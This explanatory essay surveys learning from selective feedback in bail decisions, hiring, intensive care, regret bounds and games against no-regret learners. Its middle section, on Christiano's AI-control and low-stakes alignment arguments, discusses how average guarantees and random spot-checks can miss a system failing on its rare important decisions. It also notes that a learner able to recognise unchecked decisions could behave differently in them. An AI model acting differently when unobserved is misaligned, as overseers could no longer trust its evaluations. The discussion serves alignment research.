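A judge who disagrees with a program may be making a mistake, but she may also have information the program lacks, or put more weight on keeping innocent people out of jail. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when data can rule out these other explanations. Data can never do so without further assumptions, because some combination of values and private information will justify any pattern of decisions if every characteristic of a defendant may affect how much the judge minds jailing him, or if we assume nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

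One of Rambachan's remedies uses lenient judges' records to put bounds on how often the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have failed to appear. In the earlier example, the lenient judge released 900 people, of whom 180 failed to appear. The 100 people she jailed would have added between 0 and 100 failures, so a caseload of 1,000 contains between 180 and 280 people who would fail to appear if released. The strict judge has a similar caseload and saw 150 failures among the people she released, so the 200 she jailed must include between 30 and 130 more. Their failure rate would have been between 15 and 65 per cent, which means it is partially identified, like the value of untried treatments in a hospital's records.

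A judge who released everyone would reveal the failure rate for the whole caseload. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses the variation among real judges to estimate the failure rate for such a "supremely lenient" judge. In the example, failures rise from 150 to 180 as releases rise from 800 to 900. A straight line through these points gives 210 failures if all 1,000 defendants were released. That figure is an extrapolation, but a shorter one when some judges release nearly everyone.

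Rambachan's other remedy is to assume that certain characteristics affect a judge's predictions but not her values. For example, a judge may treat defendants of different races differently for reasons other than risk, but missed court dates matter to her only as evidence about risk. Among defendants of the same race, she should then release anyone whose risk seems below some fixed cutoff.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants with many missed dates, and 50 per cent of them fail to appear. She also jails some defendants of the same race with no missed dates, and the bounds show that at most 40 per cent of them would have failed to appear. If her predictions were accurate, the first group's average risk would be below her cutoff and the second group's would be above it. Her cutoff would then have to be at least 50 per cent and at most 40 per cent, which is impossible, so her predictions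 were inaccurate. This conclusion holds whatever private information she had in the courtroom. She could have jailed fewer people and had fewer failures to appear.

Rambachan looked for such reversals judge by judge in the New York data and estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These judges respond too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The earlier comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, which required assuming that they had the same values and equally good private information. Rambachan's test does not need that assumption, but it can still wrongly flag a judge if missed dates affect that judge's values. It also cannot show why the mistakes occur. Judges might make the same ones even if they could see what jailed defendants would have done.

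In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan also simulated having a program decide cases in place of the judges who made mistakes. He measured social welfare as a weighted average of failures to appear and detentions, and used the worst case that the missing outcomes allowed. When the program decided only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, welfare never fell and sometimes rose by as much as 20 per cent. But when it decided every case, welfare fell by as much as 25 per cent under some weightings.

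*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines a related question about programs already in use: could another program be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them less equally? Suppose a lender's program approves type A applicants and rejects type B. There are 100 applicants of each type, and earlier lenders approved 90 of each. Of the approved applicants, 30 of type A and 70 of type B repaid. The current program makes between 130 and 150 mistakes, depending on whether the 20 applicants rejected by earlier lenders would have repaid. A program that approved type B and rejected type A would make between 50 and 70, so it is more accurate whether or not those 20 would have repaid.

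If the two types are equally common in both groups, the switch also leaves each group's approval rate unchanged. Liu and colleagues measure unfairness by the gap between these rates, which a regulator can calculate without seeing any outcomes, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. They give a test for whether the existing program could be among the best available under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If the program fails, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

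They can also identify the full set of best available trade-offs, but only by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same expected outcome whether or not anyone observed it. A judge with useful private information would violate this assumption. The work is theoretical so far, and applications to real data are in preparation.

### Why employers trust their own judgement

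Employers can rarely compare their choices with those of a more lenient colleague who had similar applicants. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, argue that people who select others can become very confident without any skill, because they see only how the people they accept turn out. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and a manager chooses 50 by tossing a coin. On average, 40 of the 50 he hires will succeed, and 40 of the 50 he rejects would have succeeded too. He would need to compare these two rates to measure his skill, but he sees only the first, and a success rate of 80 per cent looks like proof of good judgement.

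Hiring someone may also improve the outcomes a manager sees. New employees receive training and encouragement, so some succeed because he hired them. Einhorn later gave the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip badly. He gives them poor service, and their small tips confirm his opinion. These are arguments about what people can learn from experience, not measurements of real managers, and they don't imply that selection is usually worthless.

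In 1979, the University of Texas medical school in Houston came close to making the missing comparison between accepted and rejected applicants. It had already chosen its class of 150 when the state legislature told it to admit 50 more. It had to take them from applicants it had interviewed and rejected, most of whom it had ranked near the bottom of about 800. In *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students*, DeVaul and colleagues (1987) followed both groups through medical school and the first year of postgraduate training and found no meaningful differences in dropout, academic performance or clinical performance.

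This evidence is unusually direct because it includes the rejected applicants' actual outcomes. It suggests that the interviews and ranking added little, but it does not show that admissions standards were useless. The school had already used grades and other records to decide whom to interview, so the weakest applicants never entered the comparison. The groups were also small. If graduation rates were about 80 per cent, a comparison of 50 students with 150 could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points.

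Most managers never learn how the people they rejected would have done, so their estimates of applicants' success rates depend on what they assume about those people. Suppose a manager hires 50 of 100 applicants and 40 of them do well, while 20 of the 50 he rejected would also have done well. The true success rate among all 100 applicants is 60 per cent. He will estimate 80 per cent if he remembers only the outcomes he saw, or 40 per cent if he counts every rejected applicant as a failure.

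Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested these possibilities in *Constructivist Coding*. People in their experiments learned to accept or reject cases, and some saw outcomes only for the cases they accepted. Their later judgements suggested that they had filled in the missing outcomes with what they expected, so they remembered rejected cases as failures. Elwin's later paper, *Living and Learning* (2013), describes how this habit can reproduce the beliefs people start with. A manager who fills in outcomes this way treats his own predictions as evidence that they were right.

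But in the 2007 experiments, people with selective feedback also decided about as well as those who saw every outcome. Assuming that rejected cases would have failed is often correct if the learner is already good at choosing. It also offsets the bias of remembering only accepted cases, which tend to turn out better than average. The laboratory tasks were simple and gave people many chances to learn, whereas a hiring manager may wait years to find out whether one choice was good.

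### How bad experiences end sampling

Selective feedback can also bias a learner that never fills in missing outcomes. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones afterward.

Suppose a new supplier is equally likely to bring a firm a gain of 1 or a loss of 1 on each order, so that its average value is 0. Many firms each place one order. The half that lose money never order again, and the half that gain place a second order:

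| First order | Second order | Share of firms | Firm's average experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | none | ½ | −1 |
| gain | loss | ¼ | 0 |
| gain | gain | ¼ | +1 |

The firms' estimates of the supplier's value average −0.25 per order. The average would be 0 if every firm had placed two orders regardless of the first result. As with the lender, later results can correct a firm's overestimate but not its underestimate.

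The bias comes entirely from the decision to stop using the supplier, since none of these firms dislikes risk or misremembers its results. It is stronger for options with variable results, because they are more likely to start with a bad run. Rothschild showed that a single rational seller may abandon a good price, and Denrell and March showed that a whole population of learners will lean towards safe and familiar options. Their results come from models of learning, so they establish that the bias can arise, but not how large it is among real firms. The bias shrinks if a firm can watch other firms' dealings with the supplier or occasionally tries the supplier again.

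*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Li, Raymond and Bergman, applies the second remedy to job applications at a Fortune 500 company. An ordinary screening program recommends interviews for the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The alternative adds a bonus to each prediction that is larger when the prediction is more uncertain. For example, the company might have interviewed 400 applicants from familiar universities and hired 10 per cent, and interviewed 25 from an unfamiliar one and hired 8 per cent. The standard errors are about 1.5 and 5.4 percentage points. If the bonus is two standard errors, the familiar universities score about 13 and the unfamiliar one about 19, so the program recommends applicants from the unfamiliar one. If they turn out to be weak, the bonus shrinks as the company interviews more of them, and the program stops recommending them.

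In simulations with the company's past applications, both programs selected applicants with a higher chance of being hired than those the human screeners had chosen. The ordinary program selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, and the exploring program selected more. Hiring results were known only for applicants the company had interviewed. For the others, Li, Raymond and Bergman relied on reweighting and on differences between lenient and strict screeners, much as the bail studies did with judges. They did not run the programs on live applications. They also measured success by whether the company hired the applicant, so a strong applicant whom its interviewers consistently undervalued would count as a failure.

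### When a prognosis leads doctors to withdraw treatment

After a cardiac arrest, many patients who reach hospital are in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw it, and the patient dies. Suppose 10 of 100 such patients would have recovered with continued treatment, but the doctors believe none would and withdraw it from all of them. The hospital then records 100 deaths. A lender has no repayment record for an applicant it rejected, but the hospital has a recorded outcome for every patient, and these outcomes seem to confirm the doctors' belief. Clinicians call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

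Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients who came to one US hospital between 2010 and 2022. Only 1,068 had a usable outcome: 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive, and 342 had a poor outcome. For the remaining 1,429, nobody could tell whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and organ failure or another cardiac arrest had cut short the treatment of the other 562. Based on the known outcomes alone, anywhere from 29 to 86 per cent of all patients could have recovered.

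The missing outcomes were concentrated among the sickest patients. Of about 1,250 patients in the most severe category of coma, roughly 950 had no usable outcome. About 63 of the other 300 recovered, a rate of 21 per cent, but the doctors did not choose at random whose treatment to continue. Without assumptions about the 950, the recovery rate for the whole category could be anywhere from 5 to 81 per cent.

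Shen and colleagues used expert opinion to fill the gap. In an earlier study, between three and five specialists had read a summary of each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Most of the estimates were 1 per cent or lower. Shen and colleagues then trained programs to predict recovery from facts available early on, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. They varied how strongly each program had to agree with the specialists, and how much weight it gave to patients with a known poor outcome:

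| Program | Ranking score, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate agreement with specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong agreement with specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The ranking score is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher probability than one who did not. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Both scores use real outcomes, but the last column measures agreement with guesses.

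The three programs have almost identical ranking scores, a measure researchers often use to compare such programs. But for patients without a usable outcome, the first program's predictions differ from the specialists' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the third program's by 5. A hospital that compared only ranking scores, using only patients with known outcomes, could choose any of the three without noticing that they would give very different advice about the patients most likely to lose treatment.

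The third program agreed more closely with the specialists but predicted outcomes poorly. Its Brier score was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone. It matched the specialists largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for almost everybody, including patients who recovered. It also gave low predictions to patients whom every specialist had rated above 1 per cent, a threshold that can affect whether doctors discuss ending treatment. Moderate agreement preserved more of the difference between these patients and those whom every specialist considered nearly hopeless.

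The data cannot show which program is right about the 1,429 patients. The first was trained only on people whose treatment continued long enough to show a result, so its estimates may be too optimistic. The specialists may be too pessimistic, because their experience comes from a field where doctors often withdraw treatment from patients like these. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of expert belief rather than as the truth. Comparing doctors who withdraw treatment readily with those who wait longer might provide real outcomes, since practice varies between doctors and hospitals. As with the judges, the comparison would be informative only if the doctors' patients were similar to begin with.

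## Why can a learner with low regret still fail at the decisions that matter most?

A hospital could choose treatments with a program that has a proven regret bound and still never learn whether its most serious decisions were right. A regret bound limits the total loss across decisions, so it doesn't show which decisions caused the losses. It also holds only for rewards within a known range, and only for rounds whose outcomes the program observes.

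Suppose a learner makes 10,000 decisions, 9,900 with stakes of 1 and 100 with stakes of 1,000. If it takes the worst action in 100 of the small decisions, it loses 100 of the 109,900 at stake. If it takes the worst action in all 100 large decisions instead, it loses 100,000. Both cases have 100 errors, so an error count doesn't distinguish them.

### How the bound depends on the stakes

With full feedback, a standard method keeps its regret against the best of N fixed actions to at most

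$$R_T\le r\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

where r is the range, meaning the largest stakes that any round may have. For ten actions and 10,000 decisions with stakes of 1, the bound is about 107, or 1 per cent of the total at stake. The method first divides every reward by r to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, so regret on the original scale is r times as large. With 100 decisions at stakes of 1,000, r is 1,000 and the bound rises to about 107,000. A learner that took the worst action every time could lose only about 2,600 more than that, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

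The bound is this weak because it allows for stakes of 1,000 in every round. If all 10,000 decisions were that large, 107,000 would again be 1 per cent of the total. A learner that knows in advance how large each decision will be can tune the same method to the individual stakes r<sub>t</sub>, and its bound becomes

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2}$$

In the example, the bound is about 10,700, a tenth of the total at stake, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 large decisions. For n decisions of equal size, the bound is about 1.07/√n of the total at stake, which is 1 per cent for 11,500 decisions and 11 per cent for 100. For a single decision it is more than 100 per cent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a choice that comes up only once.

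Bandit feedback makes the guarantee even weaker. A standard bound is 2r√(TN ln N), which is about 960 when all the stakes are 1. When the range r is 1,000, the bound is 960,000, almost nine times the most the learner could lose.

These figures also assume that the learner sees the outcomes of its large decisions. If it sees only the outcomes of the 9,900 small ones, the full-feedback theorem bounds its regret on those by 107 but gives no bound for the 100 large ones. If one of two actions earns 1,000 in each large decision, the other earns nothing, and no signal shows which is which, then by the two-world argument any learner loses at least 50,000 on average in one of the two worlds, even if it meets the bound of 107 on the small decisions.

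### Good totals with bad important decisions

In *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what we could safely build from a program if we knew only that it predicts, in total, at least as well as any human could. He describes a program that is much better than people at predicting some trivial detail. Each success at this adds to its lead over humans, and for each point of that lead, it can get an important prediction completely wrong and still match them overall.

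Suppose the program makes 9,900 trivial predictions and 100 important ones, and each correct prediction scores 1. A human gets half of the trivial ones and all of the important ones right, for a score of 5,050. The program gets 60 per cent of the trivial ones right and every important one wrong, but it scores 5,940 and so meets the guarantee.

Christiano considers this behavior very unnatural for a predictor. His example shows how little the guarantee rules out, not what a real program is likely to do. He proposes comparing the program with people who can consult it. They could copy its trivial predictions and use their own judgement on the important ones, which would score 6,040 and give the program a regret of 100 against them. But a regret bound of 107, the figure for ten strategies and 10,000 predictions, would still permit that. This comparison therefore rules out the bad program only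 if the bound is tighter or important predictions count for more in the score. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

### When no small set of decisions matters much

Christiano later argued that regret guarantees of this kind are enough if the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases.

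His formal version measures each decision by its effect on everything that follows. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected total value if the system gives output y in round t and then behaves in every later round as an aligned system would, meaning one that does what its operators want. Let y<sub>t</sub> be the actual output and y*<sub>t</sub> the aligned one. Because U<sub>t</sub> already assumes aligned behavior from the next round on, U<sub>t+1</sub>(y*<sub>t+1</sub>) equals U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>). The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls in each round:

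$$U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Suppose aligned behavior throughout would be worth 100. If the first output lowers the attainable value to 98, the second leaves it there and the third lowers it to 97, the total shortfall is 2 + 0 + 1, or 3. A method that keeps the total shortfall small does nearly as well as an aligned system, even when decisions have lasting effects.

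The goal is a shortfall of order ρk√T, where ρ is the most that any one output can change the expected value and k is the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The product ρk limits the damage the system can do before retraining. Leaving out constants, if ρ and k are both 1, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is about 100 out of a possible 10,000. If ρ is 1 but retraining takes 100 rounds, the shortfall is 10,000, the full amount. If k is 1 but some decisions have stakes of 1,000, the shortfall is 100,000, so the argument fails for the learner with 100 large decisions in much the same way as the earlier bound.

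Christiano proposes the low-stakes setting as an easier part of the alignment problem to solve first, but he does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. He thinks disaster is possible even in this setting. If safeguards made every large change slow, a system could still make things worse through thousands of small steps that nobody understood.

The argument also assumes at first that someone can calculate U<sub>t</sub> exactly. Christiano acknowledges that this is impossible, partly because the best decision may depend on facts we get no feedback on for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as the aligned one in expectation, judged by current beliefs. Low stakes limit the harm from each error, but the missing outcomes remain unobserved. If the evaluator is wrong about which action is better and never finds out, the system can repeat the same small error in every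 round, and the total loss grows linearly with T.

Theorists have proved the √T rate for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, only when the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate low points where training can get stuck. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice, because training difficulties should hurt aligned and unaligned systems about equally and the experiments he knew of fitted the theory. One critic replied that it may be more relevant to compare the system with whatever would do the job in its place, such as human workers. A system that came close to the best trainable model could still do worse than that alternative.

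### Evaluating a random fraction of decisions

Carefully evaluating every decision often takes too many resources. A critic pointed out that the theorem Christiano had cited assumes the learner sees its loss after every decision. Christiano answered that evaluating a fraction x of the decisions, chosen at random, is enough. Each decision then has the same chance of being evaluated, so the evaluated decisions contain on average a fraction x of the total regret. If B bounds the regret over the evaluated decisions, B/x bounds the total.

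If a learner makes a million decisions, each with stakes of 1 and ten possible actions, and evaluators check 1 per cent of them, its regret on the roughly 10,000 checked decisions is at most 107. Its regret on all million is then at most about 10,700. If evaluators checked every decision, the bound would be about 1,070. Checking a hundredth as many makes the bound only ten times as large, because the learner's own bound is smaller on the shorter sequence of evaluated decisions.

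Random checks are much less effective for rare, large decisions. If evaluators check 200 of the earlier 10,000 decisions at random, they can expect to see only two of the 100 large ones, and there is a 13 per cent chance that they see none. Even a learner that knows the stakes in advance then has a bound of about 76,000. If the evaluators instead use the same 200 checks on all 100 large decisions and a random 100 of the small ones, and the learner treats the two groups separately, its bounds are about 10,700 for the large decisions and 1,100 for the small ones. The total of 11,800 is less than a sixth of the bound with random checks.

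Inverse propensity scoring can correct for unequal chances of evaluation if every chance is known and above zero. But if some decisions have no chance of evaluation, the calculation leaves out their regret. Suppose evaluators check only decisions that are quick to judge, all of them minor. They may find almost no regret in 9,900 decisions, but they cannot reweight that result to estimate regret in the 100 they never check.

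In an example from Christiano's 2015 post, someone trains a question-answering program on questions whose answers people know, then uses it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Many rules fit the training answers equally well. One gives the correct answer to every question, while another gives the answer the trainer would have given. If these two rules agree on every question the trainer can check, no test can distinguish them, but they may still disagree on the questions the program was built to answer. *Online guarantees and AI control* acknowledges that unlabelled examples can reduce the feedback a program needs, but not to zero.

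Another advantage of a random sample is that nobody can tell beforehand which decisions will count. A learner or outside party that can recognize the unchecked decisions can deliberately behave differently in them.

### Objections to relying on averages

An average can also hide important failures even when the evaluation is sound. One critic observed that the value of a set of decisions is often not the sum of their separate values. For example, if a program writes 1,000 characters of code and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that the code contains no errors is only about 37 per cent, and one error may be enough to crash it.

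Christiano replied that the evaluator should score each decision by the difference it makes, and could penalize the first mistake heavily. He conceded that a learner can still get stuck. If a prize requires three correct answers and the learner has none, getting one right earns nothing. In his formal version, the code example isn't low-stakes relative to the program's value, because the first wrong character can destroy all of it, so ρ is large.

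A system can split a large task into small decisions and take a vote on each. This works well if the voters make mistakes independently, but if they share a false belief, they will all be wrong at the same time. Christiano agreed that this makes it impossible to separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of the work, and said he had spoken carelessly in suggesting otherwise.

The longest exchange was about when regret occurs. If a learner's regret so far is 1,000 below its bound, it could get the next 1,000 decisions wrong, each with stakes of 1, and still be within the bound. Christiano accepted this, but he planned to apply the average guarantee to a task where individual failures do little harm. One program would repeatedly search for situations in which another behaves dangerously. If 10 per cent of the searches fail, the operators waste those searches, but the second program doesn't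 become dangerous in 10 per cent of situations. To guard against 1,000 failures in a row, they could run 1,001 searches, which he expected to take a tiny part of the training time.

The plan needs a reliable way to score the searches, because a search that misses a danger looks the same as one where there is none. It also works best before deployment. The critic pointed out that the learner could still incur the remaining regret afterwards, when a change in circumstances produces new errors and human feedback may be too slow to correct them. Christiano agreed and said that any machine-learning system has this problem. He hoped to break difficult questions into ones so simple that the parts learned from humans would work in any circumstances, or to remove the need for human feedback altogether. He thought he had a better than 50 per cent chance of achieving one or the other, provided that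 his general method worked at all.

### Outcomes that arrive late

When outcomes arrive late, a learner can repeat a mistake many times before it sees any evidence against it. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls the losses that build up in the meantime a hidden debt. If outcomes arrive 99 rounds late, a learner can take a harmful action 100 times before it sees the first result, losing up to 100 at stakes of 1 or up to 100,000 at stakes of 1,000. If there are only 100 large decisions and they come one after another, the learner will have made all of them before it sees the result of the first.

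For bandits, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order √T + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays and the losses lie between 0 and 1. A constant delay of d rounds makes D about dT. Over 10,000 rounds with a delay of 99, √T is 100 and √D is about 995, so the bound is roughly 11 times the bound without delay. That is close to the tenfold increase from running copies of a program in rotation. If every outcome arrives only at the end, √D is about 0.7T, so regret again grows linearly with T.

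Hu and colleagues designed an algorithm for a learner that already has a trusted policy, such as a standard medical treatment. It starts by following that policy almost all the time and moves away from it only when the recorded losses show that another option is better. Because delayed losses might reverse this comparison, the algorithm requires extra evidence, in an amount that grows with √D, before it experiments more. Its regret against the best action grows as √T + √D, up to logarithmic factors, and its regret against the trusted policy grows at most logarithmically with D.

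However, the trusted policy must take every action with at least some fixed probability. Lattimore had proved that a learner whose regret against one fixed action stays constant must have linear regret in some other case, because it can hardly ever try anything else. A hospital whose standard policy never uses a treatment it considers dangerous therefore can't have this guarantee. If it gave that treatment with a probability of 1 per cent in each of 100 serious cases, it would use it about once on average, which may already be too often.

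### Delays that keep growing

The delay before feedback arrives can grow without limit. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study a learner that predicts the results of computations too large for it to run. It learns from smaller computations as they finish, but by then it is predicting much larger ones, so it waits longer and longer for each answer.

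Average regret can fail to approach zero even for a perfect forecaster. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts a series of fair coin flips, making one prediction before seeing the first flip, ten before seeing the second, 100 before seeing the third, and so on. Its loss is the squared error, so always giving heads a probability of 50 per cent loses 0.25 per prediction. No forecaster can expect to do better, because earlier flips carry no information about the current one.

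The forecaster can do much worse than a gambler who is always certain of heads. After five coins there have been 11,111 predictions, 10,000 of them about the fifth coin. If that coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 1,111 and the forecaster about 2,778, so the forecaster's regret is at least 1,667, or 15 per cent of the largest possible loss. If it lands tails, the forecaster has the same regret against a gambler who is always certain of tails. The next coin counts for 100,000 predictions, so the earlier results are too small to offset it. Any other forecaster has the same problem, since it would have to lean towards the correct outcome on every coin to avoid high regret against both gamblers.

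The learner has made 11,111 predictions but seen only five coins, so it has less evidence than the number of predictions suggests. One of those coins decides nine tenths of the score. The long delay effectively turns 10,000 small decisions into one large one, so assuming low stakes per decision helps only if the delay is also short.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give up average regret as the measure. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on selected predictions spaced far enough apart to be independent, so the gamblers can't win by being right about one coin 10,000 times. Giving later predictions less weight would also stop the gamblers from winning, but it fails in a similar environment designed to defeat it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if one of the forecasters available to EvOp makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence of the outcomes, the difference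 between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's shrinks to zero along that subsequence.

This guarantee is weaker than a regret bound in the way that matters for important decisions. EvOp eventually predicts well, but the limits on how long that takes and how much it loses first are very loose. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a first step rather than a practical algorithm. The theorem also requires that every outcome in the subsequence almost surely appears at some point, so it allows any finite delay but does not cover outcomes that never arrive.

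## How can an opponent profit from a learner with low regret?

A learner can be predictable even if it sees every outcome immediately, and an opponent who knows how it learns can profit from that. Regret compares what the learner earned with what the best fixed action would have earned on the same sequence of rewards. An opponent who influences those rewards can choose a sequence that leaves the learner with almost no regret but earns the opponent far more than it otherwise could.

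### Learners that follow past totals

Many standard methods mostly take whichever action would have earned the most so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such methods mean-based. Over T rounds, a method is γ-mean-based if it takes an action with probability at most γ whenever the total that action would have earned so far is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. If γ is 0.01 and T is 10,000, the learner takes an action that is more than 100 behind with probability at most 1 per cent. Common versions of multiplicative weights, where an action's probability grows exponentially with its total, are mean-based. So are common versions of EXP3, which does the same with bandit feedback.

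Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, an opponent can earn nearly the game's Stackelberg value per round from any learner with sublinear regret. This value is the most the opponent could earn per round from a player who doesn't learn, if it publicly committed to a mixture of actions and the player picked his best response, breaking ties in the opponent's favour. Against a learner, the opponent plays the mixture that earns the Stackelberg value, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one. Choosing any other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't do it often.

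### Switching halfway

Against a mean-based learner, the opponent can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value. In a game from Deng and colleagues, the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 is √γ, with γ = 0.01. The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the opponent −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

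Now suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always takes the action with the highest past total. The opponent plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest:

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | none |

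The opponent earns nothing until about round 5,500, while the learner plays Left. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 4,500 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each, for a total of 9,000. With more rounds and a smaller γ, the opponent's average approaches 1 per round.

Over the whole run, the opponent plays Top and Bottom equally often, as in the Stackelberg solution, but it profits by playing Top first and Bottom later. If it mixed them, the learner would choose Right throughout, and the opponent would lose 2 on every Top and gain 2 on every Bottom. It avoids those losses by playing Top while the learner prefers Left. The early rounds also make Mid look so bad that the learner never switches to it, even though Mid is the best response to Bottom.

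### Does the learner have anything to regret?

The learner in this example earns 500 in the first half, loses 500 in the next 500 rounds, and earns nothing after that. Its total is 0, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its regret is zero. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) shows that any mean-based learner has sublinear regret in this game, and suggests calling such learners predictable instead of exploitable. The learner is also no worse off than in the Stackelberg solution, where it would earn 0. According to the paper, both players may even gain in some other games.

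Being mean-based doesn't guarantee low regret either. Durmann and Kleber give an example in which two actions alternate in earning 1, after a first reward of ½ that makes the lead keep changing. A learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far is wrong every time, while sticking with either action would earn about ½ per round. But they also prove that one version of EXP3 is mean-based and has sublinear regret, even with bandit feedback.

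Swap regret, a stricter measure, does detect the problem in the switching game. It is the most a learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and using it in every round where the learner took that action. The learner took Right in 4,500 rounds, and the opponent played Bottom in all of them. Mid would have earned 1 in each, so the learner's swap regret is 4,500.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can earn at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus a vanishing amount, from any learner whose swap regret is sublinear. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the opponent's average play in that group, because otherwise replacing it would yield a large gain. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can earn when the learner plays a best response, so the opponent can't average more than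 that in any group. Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any method with sublinear regret into one with sublinear swap regret.

A learner with only two actions doesn't need the conversion. It can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two single replacements, and low ordinary regret limits both. This is why the switching game needs three columns.

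### Selling to a no-regret buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness in buyers who learn how to bid. In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The value is ¼ in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows his current value when he bids and keeps separate totals for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most ¼ per round on average, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

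She can earn more by giving the item away at first. The buyer may bid either 0, which gets him nothing, or 1, which gets him the item. A bid of 1 is free for the first 6,000 rounds and then costs 1 in every round. A mean-based buyer behaves as follows:

| Buyer's value | Bids 1 until round | Total value of items received | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 12,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
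| 1 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The seller earns 4,000. When the buyer's value is ½, he gains ½ from each free item and loses ½ on each one he pays for, so his total for bidding 1 stays above zero until the last round. When his value is ¼, he loses three times as much on each paid item as he gains on each free one, so his total reaches zero after 2,000 expensive rounds. In both cases he has no regret, because he ends with zero and would also have earned zero by bidding 0 throughout.

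The seller can earn even more by offering more bidding options. Braverman and colleagues construct an auction in which each option is cheap at first and expensive later, with the phases timed so that the buyer moves from one option to the next. He buys in almost every round, whatever his value is, and overall pays nearly all of that value. In the example, the seller's revenue would approach 6,000. She doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, because the same auction works for every distribution.

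The seller can't extract more than that. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that a buyer can always bid 0 and lose nothing, so one with sublinear regret can't end up with a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper also extends full extraction to several competing buyers. This is harder because the item must go to whoever values it most, and the seller can learn who that is only from the bids. The paper's auction alternates between ordinary sales and large surcharges, and the paper describes it as fairly impractical.

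Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying more than the item is worth to him. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a brief exception to a long record of free items.

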